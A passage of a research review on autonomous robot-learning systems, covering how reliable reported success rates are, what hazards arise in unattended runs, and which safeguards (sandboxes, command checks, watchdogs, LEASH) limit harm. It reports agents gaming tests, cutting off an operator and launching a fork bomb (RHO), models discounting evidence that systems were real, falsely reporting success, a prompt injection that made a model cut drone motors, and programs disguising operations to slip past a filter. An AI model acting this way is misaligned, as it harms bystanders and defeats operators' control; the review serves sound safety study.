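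The endoscope policy's rise from 2 to 17 successes could have come from four rounds of an equally good procedure, so a rising success rate is not enough evidence on its own. People also chose the research direction at one important point, and Ng and colleagues describe the system as "human-governed".

ENPIRE comes closer in one respect, because its agents rewrite the training code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that getting better at grasping doesn't make a robot better at editing a training script, and that ENPIRE's agents provide the missing connection. But the language model stays the same throughout, so anything that makes the next round more effective has to be in the code, the data or the notes. The reported results don't compare the old and new versions of these on equal terms. The success judge also guides the training, so it can't serve as an independent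 evaluator.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-improvement. ENPIRE's title claims only that policies improve, which the pin results support, not that the agents become better researchers. Dong and colleagues similarly found that most of the systems they reviewed improve themselves in this weaker sense and that few change their own improvement process. The weaker kind is enough for someone who wants a robot to insert pins, but the stricter kind matters more for forecasts because a procedure that keeps getting better could speed up progress across many tasks.

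*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports the most direct test so far, which assessed one robot agent against the six levels in simulation. The agent's improvements carried over to other tasks. It also made one lasting change to its own method of improvement, but repeated runs did not establish that the new method was better. In an earlier attempt, the agent had filled the description of its method with operating instructions for that particular robot. This did not count as a better way to learn because the researchers required a method to work for any robot.

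## How much does a reported success rate prove?

Even if a success judge never made a mistake, a success rate would still be an estimate from a limited number of trials. A mediocre policy can score well by chance, and an agent that tests many policies many times is more likely to see this happen. The rate also describes one robot in one room over a few hours, and conditions there can change.

### What 50 successes in a row show

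On pin insertion, Xiao and colleagues required ENPIRE's agents to achieve 50 successes in a row. If trials are independent and the policy truly succeeds with probability $p$, it gets through 50 trials without a failure with probability $p^{50}$. The lowest $p$ that gives even a 5% chance of this is

$$p = 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.942.$$

Fifty straight successes are good evidence that a policy succeeds at least 94% of the time, a figure statisticians call the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. But the same result can't distinguish a nearly perfect policy from one that fails once in 17 trials.

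A version of the calculation that allows for failures gives bounds for other results:

| Result | Measured rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 17 of 21 (the endoscope policy) | 81% | 62% |
| 26 of 30 (*SimEX* on real arms) | 87% | 72% |
| 50 of 50 (ENPIRE's goal for pins) | 100% | 94% |
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% |
| 297 of 300 | 99% | 97% |

ENPIRE's headline success rate of 99% can't come from a single set of 50 trials, because one failure in 50 gives 98%. Xiao and colleagues don't say how many trials the figure is based on. If there were 100, the true failure rate could be nearly five times the reported 1%.

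The 94% bound also assumes that someone chose the 50 trials in advance. An agent that keeps testing until it sees 50 straight successes gets a new window of 50 with every trial. A policy that succeeds 97% of the time passes any given window with probability $0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$, but its chance of passing at least one of ten separate windows is 91%. When the windows can overlap, the average number of trials before the first such streak is

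$$\frac{p^{-50} - 1}{1 - p}.$$

This comes to about 120 trials for a policy with a 97% success rate and 240 for one with a 95% rate, so either would probably pass within a day of continuous testing. A 90% policy would need about 1,900 trials. The streak still rules out poor policies, even with no limit on attempts.

### Stopping at a good moment

Ending a test when the results look good, called optional stopping, also distorts comparisons between policies. Yu ran 200,000 computer simulations in which an old and a new policy were equally good, each succeeding 56.5% of the time. Yu compared them with McNemar's test, which runs both policies from the same starting states and counts only the cases where one succeeded and the other failed. If the policies are equally good, those cases should split about evenly, and the test should wrongly favor the new policy about 5% of the time. When Yu checked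 the test after every 100 trials, up to 1,200, and stopped as soon as it favored the new policy, the error rate rose to 16.1%.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding trials to a finished test and running the test again causes the same problem. Robotics researchers are strongly tempted to do this because they often have only 10 to 60 trials per policy and the result is often unclear. Their alternative, STEP, is a sequential test, so the experimenter may look at the results as they arrive. The experimenter sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. After each pair of trials, a precomputed rule determines whether to continue or to declare one policy better. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

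STEP handles only success and failure. N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced, also accepts partial scores, so it can distinguish a policy that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The bettor starts with $X_0 = 1$, and after each pair of trials the money becomes

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\left[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\right],$$

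where $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and $\xi_n$ is the share of the money at stake. If the new policy is no better, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore check after every trial, stop when it reaches 20, and still have an error rate of at most 5%. With half the money at stake each time, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeded would be enough, provided that the old policy never won a pair. On data that included more than 4,500 hardware trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number.

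Even efficient tests need a lot of robot time when the difference between two policies is small. In Yu's simulations, the better of two sequential tests detected a true improvement of eight percentage points 86% of the time, after an average of 700 trials. ENPIRE's later refinements to the pin policy added about one percentage point each. An ordinary test would need about 3,000 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 97% to 98%. An agent may still reasonably keep such a change without that evidence, since little is lost if the change turns out to make no difference.

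### Picking the best of many

An agent that tests many policies and keeps the highest scorer will usually overestimate that policy's success rate, because the highest score tends to belong to a policy that was both good and lucky. In one of Yu's campaigns, a loop spent five days trying to improve a policy on ten simulated tasks. The second round produced a policy that scored 63% over 100 trials, and no later policy scored higher. Over 1,200 trials, the same policy averaged 56.5%.

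The campaign had 27 rounds, and Yu calculated that picking the best of 27 such scores overstates the winner's true success rate by 9.8 points on average. An error of this size is expected, because at this success rate a score from 100 trials typically misses the true rate by about five points, and the luckiest of 27 scores is usually about ten points too high.

The effect is smaller near 100% but doesn't disappear. If an agent ran 50 trials on each of ten policies that all had a true success rate of 90%, the highest of the ten scores would average 96%. ENPIRE's agents tried dozens of ideas on the pin task, and Xiao and colleagues plot progress as the team's average best success rate. A best-so-far score can rise through luck but never fall, so part of the climb would appear even if some of the ideas did nothing.

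A required margin of improvement helps only if it is large compared with the noise. In Yu's campaign, a new policy had to beat the old one by eight points, and the lucky 63% score still passed. When Yu simulated a 12-point margin instead, the overstatement fell to 5.2 points and the number of false promotions roughly halved.

A stricter margin prevents more false promotions, but it can also miss the best policy. Yu compared several ways of choosing among eight saved versions of one policy, then scored each choice on tasks not used in the selection. The strictest rule promoted a worse version only about once in 1,000 runs, but its choices succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 60% for simply taking the last version. The last version happened to be the best in this case, but it might not have been if training had gone wrong near the end.

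The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of policies. Eight stations with one candidate each give 28 pairs. The simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance equally among the pairs, which leaves less than 0.2% for each and greatly increases the number of trials needed. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026)itself transfers a pair's allowance to the undecided pairs once the data have settled that pair. It also chooses which policy to test next and gives a partial ranking whenever the experimenter stops. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other rigorous methods. However, the experimenter has to fix the list of comparisons before testing starts, so the method suits a final contest between the stations' best policies better than a search in which agents keep inventing new ones.

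The most direct way to correct for selection bias is to test the chosen policy again on trials that weren't used to choose it. Yu's software kept these trials locked until the end. The policy then scored 53.9%, below the 70% target, so the software rejected it. With only 100 trials, that score was still uncertain by about 9.5 percentage points in either direction.

### Easier starts and changing conditions

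More trials don't help if they come from the wrong conditions. In *SEAR*'s experiments on a two-armed robot, agents practiced each task for up to 12 hours and reset the scene themselves. On most tasks, practice ended early after ten successes in a row. An operator then set up ten new scenes and ran the finished policy once on each. Of the six policies whose practice ended with ten straight successes, only one succeeded on all ten new scenes, and two succeeded on only four each.

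Luck probably doesn't explain those two results. Ten straight successes give a lower bound of 74% on a policy's success rate, and even a policy at that bound would have only about a 2% chance of four or fewer successes in ten trials. Some policies below the bound may have achieved the streak through repeated attempts, but Wang and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the starting positions. In the Push-T task, only 10 of the 64 starts Claude Opus 5 practiced on required turning the block by more than 90°, compared with six of the operator's ten scenes. In a spelling task, Claude Fable 5.1 never left a letter more than 0.48 m from an arm, but two of the operator's scenes had a letter farther away.

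Conditions can also change after a fair test. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that used two Franka arms to fold a T-shirt and succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was rearranged, the same policy failed all eight trials. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. The researchers had used the same starting positions in both tests, so they could rule those out as the cause.

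In a long autonomous run, gradual drift may be harder to notice than a rearranged room. The gripper pads wore through during practice in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, and in AutoEval a policy's success rate fell as the motors heated up. If an agent tests the old policy in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, it can't tell whether a difference in success rate comes from its change or from drift. It may reject a real improvement because the pads are worn, or keep a useless change because someone has just replaced the pads.

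Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend interleaving, which means alternating the policies within one session. They also recommend blinding, so that the person running the trials doesn't know which policy is on the robot. An automatic judge has no expectations about the policies, but blinding still matters when people stage the scenes or decide which trials to discard. The software in a loop like ENPIRE's could easily alternate each new policy with the current best, but half of the trials would then go to a policy the agent has already measured.

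Interleaving also helps keep the sequential tests reliable. In Yu's simulations, the tests' error rates stayed low when changes in conditions affected both policies equally, but when the changes affected each policy separately, the tests wrongly favored the new policy between 11.8% and 50.5% of the time.

### Would the whole experiment work again?

A thousand trials of one finished policy can measure that policy precisely, but they give little evidence of whether the agent would find an equally good one if it started over. Wang and colleagues repeated most of their simulated experiments three times. Two runs with the same language model and setup finished 20.9 percentage points apart, and two tasks went from complete failure in one run to complete success in the other. On hardware, they could do only one practice run per agent and task, so their ranking of models there is much less certain.

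Differences between runs matter most when researchers compare methods. Xiao and colleagues compared coding agents, and fleets of one, four and eight robots, without reporting results from repeated sessions. The gap between five hours and two on Push-T is large enough to suggest that eight robots are faster, but one lucky idea could account for much of it.

Repeating the run doesn't show whether the agent learned anything or simply tried more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing one long session with the best of three short ones that had the same total time. On their hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with three fresh starts, 48.5% against 46.9%. Kimi K3 did much better with the long session, 30.1% against 6.4%, because most of its short sessions ended before it had submitted a policy. In ENPIRE, some of the fleet's advantage could come from having eight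 independent chances at a good idea. A similar control would compare eight robots that share their code with eight that work alone.

### How ENPIRE's reporting compares

Li and colleagues found that reports on such systems rarely include costs, variation in results or the judge's error rate. AutoEval is one of the better examples, with figures for judge accuracy, interventions and human time. The table shows what Xiao and colleagues report about their physical experiments.

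| What a reader needs | Reported for ENPIRE | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of success | Task completed within eight retries | First-try success rate |
| Number of trials | Goal of 50 straight successes on pins | Trials behind the 99% |
| Uncertainty | | Confidence bound for the 99% |
| Selection | Chart of the pin ideas, including those that didn't help | Fresh test of the winning policy |
| Fair comparison | Same reset, judge and software at every station | Interleaved or blinded trials |
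| Repeats | | Results from repeated sessions |
| Failures | Two of three agents failed on the physical Push-T | Number of abandoned or restarted sessions |
| Human time | A few minutes of example recordings | Hours spent building and correcting the reset and judge |

Abandoned sessions matter for the same reason as abandoned policies, because a laboratory that ran five sessions and described only the best would mislead readers about what to expect from the next. Wang and colleagues disclose that they withdrew one language model after it failed to produce a valid policy on 29 tasks in a row. Human time also matters when judging speed, since 40 minutes of autonomous work on the pin task is less impressive if people spent weeks preparing for it.

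Xiao and colleagues were more careful in simulation, where they scored the competing methods on the same 40 fixed scenes. Their hardware reporting is not unusual for the field. Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that robotics papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of trials or the starting conditions.

The gaps affect some of ENPIRE's results more than others. A policy that inserts 50 pins in a row is clearly good under the conditions of the test, however many windows it had. The evidence is much weaker for the exact figure of 99%, the ranking of the coding agents and the value of individual ideas.

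Getting a better estimate of the success rate would be fairly quick. Three failures in 300 new trials would give a measured rate of 99% and a lower bound of 97%. Eight stations would each run about 38 trials, which would take about 40 minutes if each trial and its reset took a minute.

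## What can go wrong when nobody is watching?

A policy can have a high, well-measured success rate and still damage things. An autonomous run also gives rare accidents many chances to happen. If each trial has a small probability $q$ of causing damage, and the trials are independent, the probability of at least one accident in $n$ trials is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If each trial has a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident, a person who runs 20 trials in an afternoon has a 2% chance of at least one accident. Over a day of 850 trials, as in AutoEval's long test, the chance is 57%. A short test can't rule out a risk this small. Even 300 trials without an accident show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per trial is below about 1%. At a 1% risk, 850 trials would bring eight or nine accidents on average.

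A person standing beside the robot can also hear a motor straining or see a cable catching, and stop the trial before anything breaks. In an unattended run, the same small problem can continue for hours.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose robots into hazards that depend on context, behavior that conflicts with people's values even when the user means no harm, and deliberate misuse or attack. For an unattended experiment, sorting hazards by cause is more practical, because a slow model, a worn gripper and a software bug need different remedies.

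### Unexpected movements

Reinforcement learning requires trying actions whose results can't yet be predicted, and some of those results will be bad. ENPIRE reduces this risk by starting each trial close to the goal and, in the pin task, by penalizing movements that differ too much from a demonstrator's. Without such restrictions, a policy can move the arm almost anywhere it can reach.

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, GPT-6 Astra chose the target positions for real robot arms itself, without a trained policy in between. The researchers stopped testing because it repeatedly commanded unreasonable or unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. The paper's section on hardware doesn't say what broke. The researchers had the impression that the model understood the tasks better than it could carry them out safely. In separate trials with other robots, a Franka arm dropped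 a cup in mid-air and a humanoid spilled water while pouring from high up.

ENPIRE's agents don't steer the arms live, so this result doesn't directly apply to them. But the first physical trial of any new policy also tests untried movements. In the endoscopy study, an untried rule made the endoscope lunge forward faster than a person can typically react, so an attentive operator with an emergency stop would often have been too late to prevent the first contact.

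### Faulty programs

A robot can also do exactly what its program tells it and still endanger people. *Project Fetch: Can Claude train a robot dog?* (2025), by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, describes an example from the project's first phase, in August 2025. One team of Anthropic researchers was controlling a robot dog with a program that Claude had largely written. The team told the robot to walk forward at one meter per second for five seconds, but the other team was sitting at a table less than five meters away. The event's organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off before it did any damage.

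The mistake was in the team's arithmetic, not Claude's code, but the program evidently ran a timed command without checking for obstacles, even though the robot had a camera and a laser sensor. A coding agent could make the same arithmetic mistake. An ordinary software test would probably miss it, because the program works as written and the error appears only when someone compares the command with the room.

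Simulation can expose some of these faults. Li and colleagues describe a system that ran model-written programs for industrial ABB robots in the manufacturer's simulator. The simulator revealed targets the arm couldn't reach and a suction gripper that released its object at the wrong height. Checks of the code alone had missed both. Li and colleagues also cite a drone-control benchmark in which models that excelled at writing code often did poorly on physical safety.

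In ENPIRE, the agent mostly edits training code, so a bug usually affects the robot indirectly, by producing a policy that moves it badly. This makes the bug harder to find. If an error in the training code doubles the size of every movement, for example, the agent will see only that the arm keeps hitting the board.

Few physical incidents are publicly documented. Dong and colleagues found that researchers rarely evaluate physical damage, and that most safety tests examine whether a model recognizes or refuses a hazard, usually in simulation or on video. The small number of published accidents is therefore weak evidence that accidents are rare, especially since a laboratory that breaks a gripper may replace it and continue without reporting the incident.

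### Retries, wear and heat

ENPIRE allows up to eight tries in a trial. If the first try bends the pin or chips a connector, each later try presses on a part that is already damaged. The risk then rises from one try to the next, and the formula above gives too low an estimate because it assumes a constant risk.

Retries can also endanger people. A failure tends to bring someone closer to the robot, since a person may have to free a stuck object. If the policy retries automatically, the robot could start moving while that person's hands are in the workspace.

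The evidence on hardware wear and heat is mostly indirect. The overheated motors in AutoEval and the worn gripper pads in *SEAR* first showed up as a drop in the robots' reliability. But a gripper with worn pads can also drop an object, and an overheated motor may stop while the arm is holding something.

Slow models may add to the heat, because motors usually have to keep holding an outstretched arm up against gravity while the robot waits for the model. Dong and colleagues cite tests on a physical humanoid in which one manipulation trial with GPT-6 Astra took over an hour, about 90% of it spent waiting for the model. They add that developers rarely specify what the robot should do during the wait, such as hold its position, continue the last command or retreat to a safe position.

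### Wrong beliefs about the scene

An agent that is wrong about the scene can choose an action that would make sense only if it were right. In the physical battery-disassembly tests covered earlier, when the agent falsely reported success, its inventory listed screws as removed although they were still in place. If it had then tried to lift out the part those screws held, the arm would have pulled on a part that was still fastened.

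A dropped object can cause a similar problem. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes a trial in which an apple fell on its way to a fruit bowl. The agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, searched for it below the table and behind the robot, and requested positions outside the workspace. An arm that followed such commands without limits could hit the table or its own base.

A model's information about its surroundings can also go out of date before the robot acts. Many simulators hide this problem because they pause while the model computes its next action. Dong and colleagues report that when the world kept moving in a simulated test called RT-Safe, there were 12.3 times as many collisions, although the share of tasks completed barely changed, at 94.1% compared with 91.3%. The share of tasks completed without any safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

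This hazard is greatest when a language model controls the robot in real time. ENPIRE's policies run without waiting for the model, so they can respond to a moving object much sooner. The agent's slower decisions can still go out of date. For example, the agent may see an empty table and decide to start the next trial, but someone may put a cup there before the trial begins.

Some agents also act before they have gathered enough information. Li and colleagues cite SafeActBench, a test outside robotics in which every agent setup, including Claude Code and Codex, often tried to act before completing the required investigation. If agents do the same when controlling robots, they may move the arm before checking the camera.

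### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

A model can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

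No robots were involved, so any lesson for robots is an inference. The inference is plausible because robotics software often deliberately makes simulated and real robots look alike. ENPIRE's physical robot has much the same programming interface as a simulated task, and *SimEX* runs the same program on simulated and real robots. An agent that believed a real arm was simulated might try a violent movement, expecting it to do no damage.

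Telling a model whether its environment is real or simulated may not be enough. In the simulated tests in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, the instructions told GPT-6 Astra that it was controlling "a real robot embodiment". This wording might encourage a model to be careful, but a model that often encounters such false statements has good reason to give them little weight. In Anthropic's cases, the instructions made the opposite and more dangerous error of describing a real environment as simulated.

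### Damage to the computer running the experiment

A coding agent needs broad access to a computer to edit code, run it and inspect the results, and that access also lets it damage the computer. *RHO* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents repeatedly rewrite robot programs and test them in simulation. In a preliminary run, one agent wrote fixed solutions for individual test trials instead of a general program. When told to stop doing this, the agent cut off the operator's remote connection and started a fork bomb, a program that keeps launching copies of itself until the computer has no capacity left for anything else.

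The robots were simulated, so nothing moved, although the computer was real. This was a single run, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents do this, but it shows that a written instruction may fail to stop an agent. The researchers drew the same conclusion and separated the agent from the software that scored its programs.

The consequences could be worse with a physical robot. In ENPIRE, the coding agent's software shares a workstation with the policy that moves the arms, and an overloaded workstation might send the next target late or not at all. Depending on the motor controller, the arm might then hold its last position, finish its last movement, or go limp and fall. The overload could also cut off a remote operator, who would have to go to the robot to stop it.

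A training job could also interrupt the policy by using up all the workstation's memory, even if the agent didn't misbehave. This seems a more likely accident than a fork bomb.

### Successful trials can still be unsafe

Most success judges check only whether the robot completed the task. If a robot knocks over a glass while putting a pot on a stove, a judge that checks only the pot will still count the trial as a success.

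SafeVLA-Bench, a simulated benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, measures this gap by checking the record of each trial against safety rules that must hold at every moment. Tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time were unsafe in 18 to 28% of trials. Since fewer than 10% of trials failed, at least 8% of all trials were both successful and unsafe. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful trials broke at least one safety rule.

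Coding agents have the same problem. In the *SafeHarness* study, also in simulation, agents that had a library of skills but no safety harness displaced obstacles in most trials, even though researchers had told them to avoid the obstacles. An agent without the harness discussed the obstacles in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought the agent was being careful. Sinha and colleagues treat such a mismatch between a robot's reasoning and its actions as a distinct form of misalignment because it makes failures harder to foresee and debug.

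Repeated improvement could increase harmful side effects that the success rate doesn't measure. If a policy that shoves a neighboring object aside inserts the pin slightly more often, an agent that compares only success rates will keep it. ENPIRE counts a trial as a failure if the policy breaks a safety limit, but this covers only the hazards for which someone has set a limit. For example, an arm can push a cup off the table while staying within its allowed speed and workspace.

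Some harm also appears only after the trial has ended. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a blanket left on a space heater. The robot's movement and force are normal, and a camera image taken just afterward may show a tidy room. In a laboratory, a small water spill could reach a power strip several trials later. A person in the room would have time to notice, but an automatic judge would already be scoring the next trial.

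Measuring damage directly would help. Dong and colleagues describe OopsieVerse, a system for two simulators that estimates mechanical, thermal and fluid damage from contact forces, temperature changes and spilled liquids. A physical robot would need sensors to measure the same things, and a camera alone would miss much of this information.

### How often do models cause harm in tests?

*RoboRisk* tests frontier models on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks that involve hazards. In some tasks the model should refuse, while in others it must repair an unsafe plan or respond to a danger that appears during the work. Dong and colleagues report that the six models tested caused harm in 9% to 77% of tasks.

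Every task tests the model's response to danger, so these figures are not accident rates for ordinary experiments. The wide range may be more useful to someone choosing a model. Even models from the same developer differed greatly. Li and colleagues report that, without added safety checks, harm rates on the simulated tasks were 11.23% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.23% for GPT-6 Luna. A laboratory that switched models to save money could therefore greatly increase the risk without changing anything else.

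People can also deliberately manipulate a robot's model into causing harm, on physical robots as well as in simulation.

### Models that refuse in text but act on a robot

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but this training may not carry over to robot control. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), which Li and colleagues summarize, tested seven frontier models on harmful robot instructions in simulation. On average, the models refused 73% of the instructions when a user sent them as text requests. The refusal rate fell to 25% when the models wrote programs for the robot, and to 18–19% when they directly commanded the gripper's position or the joint angles. The 25% figure is the most relevant to coding agents, because they usually control robots by writing programs.

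*SayDo* (2026) suggests that the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. The study compared six models' answers about what an imagined robot should do with their actions when controlling a simulated arm, using eleven hazardous laboratory and household tasks. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in the answers to 47% with the arm. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%.

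The closed-weight models in *SayDo* showed no measurable increase. The GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, while Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% without a clear trend. A chat test would therefore have predicted these models' behavior on the simulated arm fairly well, but it would have been badly misleading for DeepSeek, which was as safe as the GPT models in chat.

In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost physical robot arm, the SO-101, in household tasks with obvious hazards, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other 11 ended without the harm only because the robot failed at the task, so a more capable robot policy could have caused more harm.

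When Grover showed the model the same camera images and asked beforehand whether it would carry out each instruction, the model declined all 15 hazardous instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones used for comparison, so it could evidently recognize the danger. During the trials, however, the control software repeatedly prompted the model only for the next movement. The model could give up, but the software presented this option as a way to end impossible tasks, not dangerous ones.

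A model may behave more safely when the interface gives it a clear way to object. This may partly explain why Grover's result looks so different from the GPT results in *SayDo*, though the tasks and measures also differed. Grover's 15 trials covered only three tasks, so they don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would ignore hazards in general.

In an experiment like ENPIRE, people choose the task, and they are unlikely to choose a dangerous one, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. Danger is more likely to arise when the scene of a harmless task changes, for example if someone leaves a knife where the robot is clearing objects away. In systems that let the agent invent its own practice tasks, the agent might also invent a dangerous one. In either case, the agent's instructions focus on raising the success rate, so it may never consider a hazard that it would have recognized if asked.

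## Which technical limits keep the robot and its surroundings safe?

If a model overlooks a hazard, a safeguard between the model and the motors can still stop the movement before it causes harm. A *hard limit* is a bound on position, speed or force that software or hardware outside the agent enforces and that the agent cannot change. A laboratory can set these limits at several levels.

| Layer | What it can stop | What gets past it |
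|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Damage to files, programs and other computers | A harmful movement that the agent has permission to request |
| Command checks | Forbidden or out-of-range commands | A permitted command that is dangerous in the current scene |
| Collision-aware planning | Paths through known obstacles | Objects missing from the planner's model, and harm without a collision |
| Real-time controller | Too much speed, force or travel, whatever the cause | Harm within the limits |
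| Hardware emergency stop | Any powered movement | Harm done before something triggers the stop |

### The software sandbox

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. In ENPIRE, each agent's sandbox covers a single code repository. The agent runs commands there without approval and has unrestricted internet access. It needs the internet to find research papers, but this access also exposes it to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads.

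*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter arrangement. Claude Opus 4.8 runs a trapped-ion experiment, which holds charged atoms in electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. The agent writes its own control programs but can reach the equipment only through a filter. The filter runs under a separate user account, and the agent's connection to it doesn't let the agent open a command line there. However, a routine scan of the repository can run the agent's files before the filter has reviewed them. Wang and colleagues have left this gap open for now to avoid slowing the agent down.

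A sandbox can also cap memory and the number of running programs, which would contain a fork bomb or an oversized training job. Running the robot from a separate computer would protect the robot better. But no sandbox can distinguish a gentle movement from a violent one. ENPIRE's agent may start trials, so even a perfect sandbox would let it start one with a policy that slams the arm into the table.

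### Checks on commands

The *action interface* is the set of commands the agent or its policy can use to move the robot. A check at this interface compares each command with fixed rules, then passes it on or blocks it.

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built such a check for drones, described in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*. Their system, DroneServer, gives a language model 98 commands and puts each one through the same sequence of checks. These cover the sender's permissions, the drone's current state, limits on altitude and speed, and a geofence (a boundary the drone may not cross). If the checks themselves produce an error, the server blocks the command.

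In one simulated mission, eleven models were told to fly a drone to a point 50 km away, far outside the geofence. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62, they issued the command but the server blocked it, so no drone left the permitted zone.

Most of the 62 refusals tested the same simple comparison, with a target obviously too far away, so they provide less evidence about harder cases, such as a drone drifting near the boundary. The geofence is also two-dimensional, and a command from another program connected to the drone would bypass the server. Ramos Silva and Burke also found faults in the safety layer, including an altitude check that could have hidden a geofence breach. They fixed these, but the faults show that a safety layer needs testing as much as the agent does.

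Another of DroneServer's safeguards failed. Before carrying out a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, the server sent the model a warning with a one-time code, and it proceeded if the model returned the code. Ramos Silva and Burke planted an instruction in the text the models read, telling them to cut the motors. Grok 4.20, with its reasoning turned off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials, each time with the simulated drone on the ground. The confirmation came from the same model that had been manipulated, whereas no reply from a model could override the geofence.

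A command check also has to let the robot move to a safe position. When the drone's position data are out of date, DroneServer refuses commands that start a movement but still accepts those that bring the drone home. A similar rule for a robot arm might block new trials but still let the arm lift away from the table.

The trapped-ion system is stricter and requires a token for every command, a one-time authorization tied to the command's exact contents. If the agent changes a single value after approval, the token no longer works. To get a token automatically, a program must first run in a simulator, which lists every hardware operation the program would perform. A filter then compares each operation with the limits the operator has set for that device. It blocks operations outside the limits and refers operations on devices without limits to a person.

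Wang and colleagues tested this filter with 1,932 programs, most of which tried to get around it. The filter approved all 631 ordinary calibration programs and rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit. Some programs that disguised a forbidden operation got through. The researchers block the agent from using the most dangerous equipment instead of setting numerical limits on it. The filter rejects any program that operates the oxygen supply, and the oven that produces the atoms has no connection to the agent.

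This method suits calibration because the program's commands are fixed before it measures anything. The simulator always returns a light reading of zero, so when a program reacts to its measurements, the simulator checks only one of the paths the program could take. A robot policy may react to new camera images 30 times a second, so one simulated path would reveal little about the next physical trial. A token could still authorize a trial with one exact version of a policy, but other layers would have to limit the robot's movements.

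*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that authorizes whole runs in roughly this way. The agent writes a request that names the task, the control method and the robot, and it can't send raw commands to the hardware. A supervisor program then runs a preflight check to confirm that the parts are compatible and the required safety settings are in place. For example, this could catch a policy that outputs joint angles for a robot that takes hand positions.

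During the run, the supervisor acts as a watchdog, monitoring regular signals, called heartbeats, from the running programs. It can end the run if the signals stop. Further checks near the robot reduce excessive movements to the allowed range and enforce limits on its speed and workspace. Liu and colleagues mainly measured task performance, so their results don't show how much damage these checks would prevent.

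A watchdog also takes time to react. If it waits 200 milliseconds for a missing heartbeat, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 10 cm in that time. The watchdog should run on a different computer from the agent, because an overload that stops the policy could otherwise stop the watchdog too.

### Checks that take the scene into account

A movement can stay within fixed limits and still be dangerous because of the objects involved. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that a collision-free path may still put an electronic device into water. Sinha and colleagues argue that nobody could list in advance every rule against such movements.

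LEASH instead uses a fast AI model to review proposals against a written safety policy and the current camera images. The model reviews the task first, then each action before it starts. It reviews the action again just before the gripper opens or pours something, because a release that was safe when the action began may no longer be safe. If the safety score is too low, the robot doesn't proceed.

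Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on RoboRisk's hazardous tasks. The table shows how often each model caused harm, including near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Model controlling the robot | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical robot, without LEASH | Physical robot, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0.00% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
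| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

LEASH achieved this without refusing everything. The share of simulated runs that ended safely and successfully rose from 79% to 81% for GPT-6 Astra and from 23% to 51% for GPT-6 Luna. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the reviews made simulated runs only 1.7% longer on average. The results on physical robots are encouraging but imprecise, since zero harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate as high as 21%.

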